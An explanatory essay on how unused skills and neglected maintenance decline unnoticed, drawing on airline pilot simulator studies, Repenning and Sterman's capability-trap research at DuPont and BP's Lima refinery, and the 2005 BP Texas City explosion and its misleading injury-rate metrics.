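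Automation usually reduces practice without ending it. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) account for this by adding the effect of new practice and training to the skill that remains. Suppose an operator's skill is 100 and a tenth of it fades each month, but daily work restores 10 points, keeping it level. If automation cuts the monthly gain to 3 points, skill drops to 93 after one month and about 50 after a year, and eventually settles at 30, which may be far too little for a takeover.

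A constant rate can mislead when people have overlearned a skill, meaning that they kept practicing after they could do it correctly. Arthur and colleagues cite a study in which people who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less of the procedure. Earlier reviewers considered overlearning the most important influence on retention. A survival rate measured on new trainees would therefore probably exaggerate how much a veteran's skill declines. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of this error, because 83 percent of the results in the 1998 analysis came from studies that did not vary overlearning or report it.

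The model also leaves out relearning, which is often fast. In one of the early experiments that Tatel describes, a psychologist named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained over 11 days. Another researcher retested his own typing after 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these experiments usually did worse on their first attempts than they had before the break, but they regained the skill faster than they had first learned it.

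Fast relearning helps operators who have some warning, such as a crew that knows it will run a plant by hand next month and can practice first. An operator who has to take over without warning depends on the first attempt. Many researchers report only an average over several attempts, during which people are already relearning, so published figures may make the first attempt look better than it is. Tatel gives this as one reason the measured losses may be too small.

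Most jobs combine skills that fade at different rates. If an operator keeps 98 percent of their manual control from one month to the next but only 80 percent of their ability to diagnose faults, then after a year they will have 78 percent of the first skill left and 7 percent of the second. The average, 43 percent, understates their manual control and overstates their ability to diagnose faults.

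### Airline pilots in the simulator

Pilots show this kind of split. In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and retested them. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) report in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* that the pilots they tested could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

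Casner and colleagues tested whether years of flying with automation have a similar effect. They had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, fly arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoned landings) in a simulator. All 16 had learned to fly without an autopilot or a flight director, the display that shows a pilot which control inputs to make. Only two said they ever practiced with both switched off.

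The pilots' manual control was mostly sound. During arrivals, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 10 percent of cases when flying by hand, compared with 2 percent on autopilot. Speed errors occurred in 15 to 23 percent of cases by hand and 8 percent on autopilot. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a moderate decline could easily go undetected in a sample of 16.

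The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally keeps track of the route. Only one completed the exercise without an error. Fifteen still knew how to tune the equipment and fly to the beacon, but seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterward, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

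The researchers also disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

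Bainbridge expected operators to lose the fine control of gain and timing first, but these pilots had kept most of it. Their manual control can be compared only roughly with their thinking, because a wrong heading and a 10-knot speed error have no common scale. No one had tested the same pilots before their years with automation, either. Those who said they sometimes practiced with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline training covers only a few familiar failures. If so, some of the pilots may never have learned to diagnose unfamiliar ones, which would be a gap in training rather than a decline in skill.

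Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) compared airline pilots who often fly by hand with those who seldom do, and found that manual handling was related to recent flying. Casner and colleagues take their description of the deficit as "rustiness" from that work. In an earlier, larger analysis, Ebbatson had found that manual flying in the few weeks before the test mattered more than total career flying hours.

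Long-haul pilots offer a sharper test because they make few landings. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. The airline picked nearly all of them at random and scheduled the session as part of their duties, so the sample was not made up of confident volunteers. After a missed approach, the researchers disabled the autopilot, and each pilot had to fly the next approach by hand, following the runway's radio guidance beam.

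Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed outside the limits for a license test. Chance could explain a gap of that size in so small a sample, but it is unlikely to explain why the captains' typical deviation from the beam was more than twice the first officers'. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Both groups had four simulator sessions a year, but the first officers' latest sessions had involved more manual flying. Practice is therefore only one of several possible causes of the difference between the two groups.

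In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul airline fleets, grouped by rank and fleet. This design separates the effect of recent practice from the effect of rank and much of the effect of age. Fleet was the strongest predictor of how accurately pilots flew the approach by hand, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

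### Comparing people or following them

Studies that compare different pilots can show that those with less recent practice fly less accurately, but not that any one pilot has become worse. The groups may have differed from the start. Poor skill could also cause the lack of practice, since pilots who are uncomfortable flying by hand may leave the autopilot on. This second problem is smaller in *Flying the Needles*, because long-haul pilots get few landings whether or not they enjoy making them. But long-haul pilots may still differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly and how tired they are.

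Many laboratory studies avoid the objection by testing the same people before and after a gap. However, most of those people are beginners who have just learned a task and then stop doing it altogether, whereas experienced pilots continue to fly, watch the automation and get some practice by hand. The 1971 experiment comes nearest to combining the strengths of laboratory studies and studies of experienced pilots, but its pilots stopped flying completely.

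In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) call aviation the best-established template for deskilling. They describe the evidence from other fields, including a contested before-and-after study of colonoscopy, as limited. Gan and Gan conclude that even in aviation, no existing evidence isolates the effect of a change in practice on later unaided performance. They propose following the same people over time and comparing records of their work with repeated tests.

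The objection therefore weakens the estimates of speed much more than the general claim that unused skills fade. Experiments on the same people support that claim, and the pilot studies mostly agree despite their different designs. It would be surprising if experts were exempt. But the half-life estimates of 6.5 and 13 months come mainly from people who had recently learned a task, and nobody has measured the half-life for veterans who supervise an automated system every day.

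### Why people miss their own decline

Repeated tests are more important because people judge their own unused skills poorly. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots how good they thought they were and had them fly five basic instrument maneuvers without automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, which published the article, the pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill. Yet their performance on all five maneuvers was below the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate.

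Gradual change is hard to notice. In the typing example, a loss of 0.06 standard deviations a month is about half a word per minute, which would be hard to distinguish from normal day-to-day variation. Pilots also get feedback mainly on the parts of the job they still do. A captain who regularly lands by hand has recent evidence of steady control but none about navigating without the computer, and may take good landings as a sign that the navigation skill is also intact.

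People also fail to notice some of their own mistakes. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, four pilots read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Someone who has lost the habit of asking what comes next gets no signal that a step is missing. The researchers also asked pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following the route while the computer flew it, and lost the skill as a result. The pilots may also have been weaker navigators to begin with.

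In a European Aviation Safety Agency survey on cockpit automation, 80 percent of 151 respondents agreed that manual and cognitive flying skills decline without practice, according to AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013). But a pilot can believe this about pilots in general and still think highly of his or her own flying, like the pilots in Gillen's study.

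## Why performance holds up at first

Pilots can overlook lost skill because ordinary flights do not test it. An organization that cuts upkeep or skilled staff gets even stronger reassurance, because its results may improve for a while. The grace period is the time after such a cut when results stay level or improve. Google's turnup team had a grace period before errors in the automation slowed its work.

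### Capability as a stock

The best-known explanation of the grace period comes from research on factories. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies that were trying to improve how they worked, in industries from chemicals to cars. They treat the performance of any process as the product of two quantities:

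performance = time spent working × capability

In a factory, time spent working is measured in labor hours, and capability in usable units per hour. Capability is a stock that depends on the condition of equipment, procedures and skill. Upkeep and improvement add to it, while wear, outdated procedures and departing staff reduce it.

A manager can change working time overnight, but capability builds up and erodes gradually. Improving the output of a simple machine takes a few months, and improving something as complex as product development can take several years. An extra hour of production yields one hour's output, while an hour spent removing the cause of a fault raises the output of every later hour until the improvement wears off.

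For *How to Save a Leaky Ship*, Lyneis and Sterman (2015) interviewed staff who maintain the buildings at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A maintenance supervisor told them that a loose fan belt might not matter for a year, until the fan shut down on a January night. The loose belt is a latent fault, a defect that causes no visible harm until other conditions activate it. Skipped inspections let such faults accumulate without the people in the building noticing.

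### Why cutting upkeep works at first

When a process falls short of its target, managers can get people to spend more time producing by asking for overtime or allowing fewer breaks. Output rises at once and the gap closes. Repenning and Sterman call this the work-harder loop. In the work-smarter loop, managers close the gap by raising capability through training, maintenance and searching for the causes of defects. This takes longer, and some attempts fail.

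People who are already fully occupied can produce more only by taking time from upkeep. In this shortcuts loop, a crew skips scheduled maintenance, and a machine that would have been idle for inspection keeps running. Output rises the same day and maintenance costs fall, because capability has not yet had time to decline. Similarly, a software engineer who skips the documentation saves time at first, but takes longer to fix bugs when she returns to the code weeks or months later.

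The reinvestment loop acts more slowly and reinforces the existing trend. Less upkeep lowers capability, which widens the gap between output and target and leaves even less time for upkeep. The loop can also help the organization, since a plant with few breakdowns has time for the upkeep that prevents them.

A calculation shows how long the benefit of cutting upkeep can last. A hypothetical crew spends 80 percent of its time producing and 20 percent on upkeep, which exactly offsets wear. Its capability is 1, so its monthly output is 0.8. The crew then stops all upkeep. Output rises to 1.0 in month 1. Capability then falls by 3 percent a month, so output in month *n* is 0.97^(*n* − 1).

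Output is still 0.81 in month 8 but falls to 0.78 in month 9, below the old level. Total output stays ahead for longer because of the crew's early gains. After 16 months, the crew has produced 12.86 units, compared with 12.80 under the old policy. In month 17, the total falls behind, at 13.47 compared with 13.60.

The dates depend heavily on how fast capability declines.

| Monthly fall in capability | First month with output below the old level | First month with total output behind | First-year output compared with the old policy |
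|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 48 | +18% |
| 2% | 13 | 25 | +12% |
| 3% | 9 | 17 | +6% |
| 5% | 6 | 11 | −4% |
| 10% | 4 | 6 | −25% |

An annual bonus for output would reward the manager for the cut as long as output then falls by no more than about 4 percent a month. At 3 percent, total output for the first year is 6 percent higher than without the cut, even though output in the twelfth month is 11 percent below the old level. Output in the second year is 26 percent lower than it would have been, but by then the manager may have moved on. At 1 percent, the manager earns a bonus in the second year too. A bonus for profit would reward the cut even more, because the crew has also saved on parts and materials.

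Real equipment seldom declines at a steady rate. Lyneis and Sterman note that a pump that fails while running can break pipes and throw metal fragments that damage other machines. The decline may therefore be slower than 3 percent at first and much faster later, which would lengthen the grace period and make its end more abrupt.

### The capability trap

A crew can also neglect upkeep without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose the same crew must deliver 0.8 units every month and does upkeep in whatever time remains. At a capability of 1, it can do this indefinitely. Then a rush order arrives, and the crew skips upkeep for two months, which lowers its capability to 0.94.

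The crew now needs 85 percent of its time to meet the quota. That leaves 15 percent for upkeep, slightly too little to keep up with wear. If upkeep builds capability in proportion to the time spent on it, the crew keeps its output at the quota of 0.8 for another 13 months, while its upkeep time shrinks from 15 percent to less than 1 percent. In the fourteenth month, it misses the quota even though it spends all its time producing.

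Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap, in which low capability takes up the time people would need to rebuild it. Escape also gets harder the longer a manager waits. Right after the rush order, a manager could have stopped the decline by accepting 0.76 units a month instead of 0.80, but a year later the manager would have had to accept about 0.67.

Lyneis and Sterman compare an organization in this position to a leaky ship. If the sailors bail more slowly than the water comes in, the ship sinks, however hard they work. MIT's buildings had reached a similar state by 2007, when engineers identified more than $1.4 billion of overdue maintenance. Between 2005 and 2007, the repair staff spent more than 85 percent of their hours responding to breakdowns and complaints. About 40 percent of their time went to urgent problems, compared with 10 percent or less at well-run organizations.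 MIT had a large endowment, a top credit rating and no shareholders demanding quick profits, yet the backlog had built up over about a century. A grace period can therefore last longer than the careers of the people who began it.

Organizations that are still improving have another reason to think a cut is safe. For *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) interviewed 56 people about two improvement programs at a division of an American carmaker. They distinguish defective products from the process problems that cause them, such as a dull cutting tool that keeps spoiling parts until someone replaces it.

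In a hypothetical plant, four new process problems appear each month and engineers fix ten. If managers cut the engineers' time so that they fix only six, the number of problems still falls and quality still improves. If managers cut it again, so that the engineers fix only three, problems accumulate. Managers have no obvious reason to expect this, because the first cut seemed to do no harm. When quality suffers, they are likely to blame something more recent than the cuts.

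### Worse before better

Recovery reverses the pattern, with output falling before it rises. If the crew in the first example restores its 20 percent of upkeep after a year of neglect, its monthly output immediately drops from 0.72 to 0.56. For the first six months, it produces less than it would have if it had kept neglecting upkeep, and it takes three years to get back to 0.72.

The crew could instead spend 40 percent of its time on upkeep. Output would drop further, to 0.42, but would be back above 0.72 in the seventeenth month if capability can rise past its original level. A manager who judged either plan after three months would probably cancel it.

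In *Why myopic policies persist?*, Rahmandad found a similar dip in a simulated company that had to divide its spending between producing its current products and getting better at developing new ones. When the company moved 10 percentage points of its budget to development, its performance fell and took about 20 months to recover. When it moved money the other way, performance rose sharply and then slowly declined.

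The same simulations also provide the best argument for short-term policies. With a fixed budget, the company did best by putting 24 percent into development. When its budget grew with its performance, the best share was 9 percent, because quick gains paid for further growth. Competition from other companies could push the best share to zero. A temporary dip was also more dangerous in a company funded by its own revenue, because lower performance reduced its budget and the company could not recover. These results come from one invented company, but they mean that a manager who refuses to accept a dip is not necessarily shortsighted. Monus and Rydzak, in *Implementing strategic insights to transform operations performance in large organizations*, describe a client who rejected their advice, saying that the organization could not tolerate any period of worse results.

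### DuPont's chemical plants

In 1991, the chemical company DuPont compared its maintenance with that of industry leaders and found that it spent 10 to 30 percent more per dollar of plant value, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. Repenning and Sterman explain this result with the capability trap. After the 1973 oil crisis, chemical companies reduced their maintenance budgets. They still had to repair equipment that broke, so they cut prevention and training. Breakdowns then increased, and emergency repairs cost more than planned ones because they involved overtime and rushed orders for parts.

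Winston Ledet, a DuPont manager, led a team that built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a board game, the Manufacturing Game. Players run a plant with frequent breakdowns. If they keep cutting prevention, their costs stay low for a while and then climb, whereas investing in it raises costs at first and lowers them later. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992.

Repenning and Sterman compare the plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993 with 23 similar plants that had not.

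| Measure | Program plants | Comparison plants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in performance with each doubling of operating experience (for program plants, the average time between pump failures) | 12% | 5% |
| Change in direct maintenance costs | −20% | +7% |

Over two doublings of experience, those rates would produce gains of about 25 and 10 percent. But DuPont did not assign the plants at random. The plants that joined may have had keener managers, or may have been doing so badly that they were likely to improve anyway.

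The company's savings are even harder to attribute to the game. Ledet, Monus and colleagues (2005), in *Modeling Sustainable Organizational Change*, report that maintenance costs had been about 3.3 percent of the replacement value of DuPont's plants for ten years before they began to fall in 1986. That was five years before the game existed, and after the company had begun trying to cut costs and plan its maintenance better. Costs reached 2.2 percent in 1994 and then rose again, and both explanations for the rise involve people no longer maintaining the gains. Ledet and colleagues blame the loss of the team that had led the effort, while Repenning and Sterman point to company-wide downsizing, which took people away from improvement work.

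### The Lima refinery

BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, had fallen into the trap after cost cuts in the 1980s. It adopted the game in 1994, along with small teams that each set out to remove a particular defect. Maintenance costs rose 30 percent in the first six months. The managers had already seen such a rise in the game and carried on.

The average time between failures of a pump rose from 12 to 58 months, as the number of failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. The baseline dates from three years before the program began, so some of the improvement may have preceded the program. The workers also had an unusually strong motive to make the pumps more reliable, because BP put the refinery up for sale in 1996 and then announced plans to close it. Another company, Clark, bought the refinery in 1998 and kept it running.

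Much of Repenning and Sterman's evidence comes from people who had a stake in the game's success, though they did not create the game themselves. Ledet took the game to other companies, including BP, after he left DuPont. The Lima figures come largely from Paul Monus, who led the changes there, and his colleagues. Monus and Rydzak say that Repenning and Sterman drew on the experience of both the refinery and DuPont.

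Jay and Roth reached a more cautious conclusion about the same program in *From Continuous Improvement to Centralized Information*, a more detached study of an American refinery they call Redberg. Roth had earlier worked there as a consultant. Failures of pumps, motors and similar equipment fell from 995 in 2001 to 674 in 2004. But downtime in the refinery's main units had peaked in 1996, three years before the program began, and the owners were also carrying out an $850 million expansion. Maintenance costs rose from 1999 to 2001 and then fell until 2003, which fits a worse-before-better recovery. They then rose again, perhaps because the refinery had gone back to reacting to breakdowns, or because it had more equipment to maintain.

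BP's Andrew oil platform in the North Sea is a clearer example of capability gradually declining. Ledet and colleagues report that teams there removed enough defects to raise production efficiency from 58 to 95 percent. The crew then had to drill new wells and meet new requirements, so it could not keep removing defects at the same rate, and efficiency fell back to its earlier level.

These cases make it believable that neglect brings a benefit at first and that recovery at first brings a loss. They are much weaker evidence for the size of the benefit.

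### When the stock is human skill

Most of these figures are about equipment, and even the Lima recovery offers little evidence about how to rebuild lost skill. One team there spent $5,000 and two weeks stopping the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members already had the skill to do this. They had known about the waste and how to fix it for eight years, but they lacked the time to act, or thought they did.

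Lyneis and Sterman count skilled workers as part of capability and their departure as erosion. Rahmandad combines lost skills, staff turnover and worn equipment in a single smooth decline. But skill behaves differently from equipment in at least three ways.

Daily output does not depend on a skill that people no longer practice, so losing the skill does not lower output the way a worn machine does. If operators are forgetting how to restart a plant by hand, monthly output will be the same whether they have kept 90 percent of the skill or 10 percent, until someone has to use it. The grace period for such a skill lasts as long as the automation works, and there may be no gradual decline in results to warn anyone.

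Skill can also disappear suddenly, when people leave. Suppose three operators can restart the plant, and each has a 3 percent chance of leaving in any month. After two years, an average of 48 percent of the skill would remain, the same as in a smooth decline of 3 percent a month, but about one plant in nine would still have all three operators and one in seven would have none. Layoffs can remove all three at once. A plant with one operator left may perform as well as a plant with three, so the first two departures can seem harmless even though the third leaves nobody who can restart the plant. Bainbridge was concerned that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, a similar grace period that ends as those operators retire.

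An operation can survive the sudden loss of many experienced people. About 100 of the Lima refinery's 458 employees left when Clark took over, including many who had led the improvements, and the program stopped. Ledet and colleagues expected the gains to disappear, but when they returned in 2003 the refinery was still improving, though more slowly. They credit the staff who stayed, such as an equipment specialist who insisted on precise work and a supervisor who taught advanced troubleshooting. The earlier teams had also removed many defects from the equipment, and those improvements remained after people left.

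Training makes recovery slower than the crew example suggests, because that example assumes an hour of upkeep does as much good when capability is low as when it is high. Training depends on the people who still have the skill, and teaching takes time from their own work. Suppose an expert can train one newcomer at a time, training takes three years, and nobody leaves. A plant with three experts can have six after three years. A plant with only one can have two after three years and four after six, so it needs six years to get back to three. A plant that has lost its last expert must first find a teacher elsewhere.

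## Why the usual measures miss the decline

Managers of a plant that has lost its last expert may see nothing wrong in their monthly figures. The loss may not have caused any harm yet because nobody has needed the expert's skill. Or it may already be causing leaks, breakdowns or skipped checks that those figures don't include.

Suppose nobody at a plant can start the boiler by hand anymore. If the automatic start has worked every time, the harm is delayed, so even perfect records would show no problem and only a drill would reveal the lost skill. If the automatic start has failed four times this year, and a mechanic from the plant next door fixed it each time without recording it, the harm is concealed, and better records would be enough to reveal it. Delay and concealment can mislead an organization at the same time, as they did at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas.

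### The Texas City explosion

On March 23, 2005, operators were restarting the refinery's isomerization unit, which makes high-octane ingredients for gasoline, after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours while the valve that should have let it out stayed closed. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapor, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured 180 other people. Those killed were working in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum under the stack.

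The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) explains why the operator at the control board did not notice how high the liquid in the tower had risen. The tower's level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet, and nobody had calibrated it for the liquid at its working temperature. At 1:04 p.m., 16 minutes before the explosion, the gauge showed 7.9 feet and falling, while the real level was 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm had failed, and the sight glass was too dirty to read. Supervisors had known before the startup that the gauge and the sight glass needed repair.

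The operator could still have caught the error by comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out. But the two figures were on different screens, and BP had not taught operators how important this comparison was. He was also running two other units. BP had estimated that the three units together took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in steady operation, and a startup takes much more attention. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The one supervisor on duty who knew the unit had left that morning for a family emergency.

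Several of these conditions date from 1999, when BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, and ordered its businesses to cut cash costs by at least 25 percent. Texas City's fixed costs fell by 23.2 percent within a year. The refinery combined two control-board jobs into one and later gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. Internal reviews in 1999 and 2001 called for a second board operator during startups, but managers did not apply the recommendation to the section that exploded.

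Training also shrank between 1998 and 2004, when the department that trained staff at Texas City and neighboring BP plants went from 28 people to eight and its budget fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million. To make up for the missing trainers, the refinery switched to computer-based lessons, a move the head of the department called "a business decision to minimize costs." The lessons taught facts, such as which alarm belonged to which piece of equipment, but gave operators little help in reasoning about an unusual event. From 2000 on, the department pressed for simulators, where operators could have practiced such events, but did not get them.

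| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1999 | BP's order to cut costs by 25 percent reaches Texas City staff |
| August 2002 | An internal study counts more than 80 leaks of oil and gas products in two years and warns of a major accident |
| October 2002 | A follow-up study blames a decade of lower maintenance spending; the same month, BP's head of refining declares a financial "crisis mode" |
| September 2003 | An audit finds the equipment in poor condition and training deficient in most areas |
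| March to September 2004 | Three major accidents kill three workers and cause a $30 million fire |
| July 2004 | Refinery managers report a "best ever" injury rate to a senior BP executive |
| Late 2004 | BP asks for another 25 percent cut in the 2005 budget; the refinery wins back less than half of it |
| January 2005 | A survey of 1,080 employees finds "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" |
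| March 15, 2005 | The refinery's safety plan warns that it will probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months |
| March 17, 2005 | The head of the refinery tells supervisors that the year's safety performance "may be the best ever" |
| March 23, 2005 | The explosion |

The explosion came five years and eight months after the order to cut costs. BP staff had described the decline in writing about three years after the order, so the company had evidence of it for the last two and a half years. The decline may have started well before 1999, because the follow-up study of 2002 found that fixed costs had fallen by 52 percent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under Amoco.

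### Measuring the wrong thing

BP judged safety mainly by the recordable injury rate, the number of work injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. In 2003 and 2004, this rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan, where safety counted for 10 percent of the bonus and cost for 50 percent. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as slips and falls. A refinery can lower its injury rate by making people hold handrails and wear gloves, without repairing a faulty level gauge.

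After the Texas City accident, BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, led by former Secretary of State James Baker. Izundu reports that the panel (2007) concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. BP's head of refining safety told investigators that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not, because the injury rate had improved.

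A more relevant figure was the number of times oil, gas or chemicals escaped from the refinery's equipment, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP tracked this number but did not use it to manage the refinery. Managers did respond to the bonus plan. In 2003 BP removed the completion of safety tasks, such as repairs recommended after an incident, from the bonus formula, and the completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004.

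BP's version of the injury rate also counted a death the same as any other injury. In a hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers, 20 injuries in one year give a rate of 1.0. If the next year has 14 injuries and three deaths, the rate improves to 0.85. Even without the deaths, a drop from 20 to 14 could easily be luck, because chance moves a count of 20 up or down by four or five in a typical year.

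Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, analyzed 17 years of data and found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random and have no discernible association with deaths. The safety magazine SHP cites a very large set of American mining data in which traditional injury measures did help predict later deaths. Both findings could be right if the link is weak and shows up only in some industries or in very large samples. Either way, one refinery has too few injuries to reveal much about its chance of a fatal accident. And because most workplace deaths do not come from explosions, even a good predictor of deaths could miss the danger at a plant like Texas City.

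Maintenance spending at the refinery was misleading in the same way. It rose by 33 percent in 2003 and 2004, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), in a statement issued with its report, attributed the increase largely to environmental requirements and the cost of accidents and outages. Because total spending does not distinguish between repairing damage and preventing it, a rise does not necessarily indicate a recovery from the earlier cuts.

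Paper records were no more reliable for managers looking for a decline in skill, because a completed form did not show that the work had been done. Maintenance staff could close a work order without doing the job. The night before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking alarms because there was no time, then initialed the checks as complete. One set of personnel records listed a yearly appraisal for every operator in the unit, but an audit put the figure at 25 percent.

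Like BP, other oil and chemical companies of the time typically relied on injury figures, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard with separate measures for the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

### Overtime and shortcuts

Even a well-chosen measure can miss a staff shortage if the remaining workers make up for it. The Texas City refinery's 1999 plan called for about 15 percent fewer employees. If the work stays the same, each remaining employee has to work about 18 percent more hours. In the four years before the Baker panel reported, operators and maintenance workers there averaged 27 percent overtime, enough for four people to do the work of five, and several exceeded 68 percent.

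A staff shortage can show up in signs such as tired operators and canceled training, which a manager who checks only whether every post is filled will miss. For example, the training coordinator for the isomerization unit and its neighbors spent only about 5 percent of his time on training. He spent the rest on other work, including standing in for the unit's superintendent and a supervisor, which kept supervision going but left less time to train new operators.

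Overtime has other causes, including absence and planned maintenance. But the 2002 study, completed before the explosion, linked the refinery's high overtime to its reduced staffing.

Shortcuts can also hide bad procedures and worn equipment. The written startup procedure required operators to fill the bottom of the tower until the gauge read 50 percent. Operators knew from experience that the level swung sharply during a startup and that running out of liquid could damage a furnace, so they filled the tower higher and controlled the outlet valve by hand. Experienced operators taught this method to newcomers. The psychologist James Reason calls such departures "necessary violations" because people cannot get the job done without them. These departures also kept managers from learning that the procedure did not work, since every startup ended with a running unit.

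Workers have reasons to keep quiet about these methods. One risk listed in the refinery's 2005 safety plan was that staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences. Repenning and Sterman found similar behavior among product engineers. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hid known defects, hoping somebody else's would be discovered first.

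### Crediting pressure for the gains

Managers can misread a decline as a success if they do not know where a gain in output came from. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a group falls short of its target by six hours of productive work per person per week. The managers think people are not trying hard enough and pressure them. The workers find two hours by taking shorter breaks and spending less time on the internet, and they take the other four from maintenance, training and process improvement.

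Output rises by six hours' worth of work, as the managers wanted. They can see the output but not the skipped upkeep, so they credit the whole gain to extra effort and overestimate what their pressure achieved by a factor of three. The gain also seems to prove that the workers had been slacking. Repenning and Sterman call this mistake the self-confirming attribution error.

The mistake gets worse with time. By the time the grace period ends, months or years have passed since the upkeep was skipped, and managers are more likely to suspect that people have started slacking again. They apply more pressure, so workers skip more upkeep. If managers then discover the shortcuts, they have another reason to distrust their workers and watch them more closely.

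In one company that Repenning and Sterman studied, a manager whose part of a project was late had to phone his boss every hour until the prototype worked. His team was already working around the clock, and the calls took up some of its time. When the prototype worked soon afterwards, the boss took this as proof that the calls had helped.

Managers could avoid the error by recording hours of upkeep as well as output. In the six-hour example, a time sheet would show four hours missing from maintenance and training. Managers could also restore those four hours and see how much of the gain remained. In the example, only two hours' worth of extra output would remain, but if pressure had produced the whole gain, all six would.

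The example is invented, and Repenning and Sterman base the theory on interviews and case studies, not on measured hours. Managers are also sometimes right that people could work harder. The response to the 2004 accidents at Texas City partly fits this pattern. Managers blamed the accidents mainly on workers who took risks and broke rules, started a program to enforce rules and punish violations, and collected 48,000 observations of people at work that year. The injury rate improved, which seemed to confirm that behavior had been the problem. But the managers also knew that the refinery was short of money and asked BP for more, so a mistaken view of the workforce can explain only part of what they did.

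### When small deviations become normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers became more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. They gradually changed their idea of what counted as normal without ever deciding to ignore a danger.

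Startups at Texas City followed a similar course. The refinery's computers held data on 19 startups of the tower between April 2000 and the day of the explosion.

| What happened during startup | Number of startups out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Liquid rose above the range of the level gauge | 15 |
| Liquid stayed above the range for more than an hour | 8 |
| Pressure exceeded the alarm limit | 14 |
| Level stayed within the gauge's range and pressure within its limit | 1 |

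BP investigated none of the 18 startups before the explosion. It had a program that should have alerted managers when a unit ran outside its limits, but nobody had switched on the reporting function, and the program had no upper limit for the level in this tower. By 2005, filling the tower past the top of the gauge was routine, so the night crew saw nothing unusual in doing it a few hours before the explosion.

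The earlier startups were weak evidence that the practice was safe. Before March 23, operators had overfilled the gauge 14 times without a disaster. If each overfilling had a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster, 14 safe ones in a row would still happen almost half the time. Even a risk of nearly one in five each time would be hard to rule out by ordinary statistical standards. The real risk also varied, because on other days the outlet valve was open for more of the startup.

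Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in a 1997 paper why working practice tends to drift toward smaller safety margins. Managers push to lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to work. Both quickly learn whether they have succeeded, but nobody gets similar feedback on how much safety margin remains, so small, sensible adjustments by many people can use it up. An ordinary variation in one person's work may then cause an accident.

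Reason's concept of latent conditions explains why the lost margin goes unnoticed. Latent conditions are weaknesses in equipment or in how people organize the work, such as a broken alarm, an unworkable procedure or a shortage of staff. They may do no visible harm for years while making mistakes more likely and weakening the safeguards that should keep a mistake from causing an accident.

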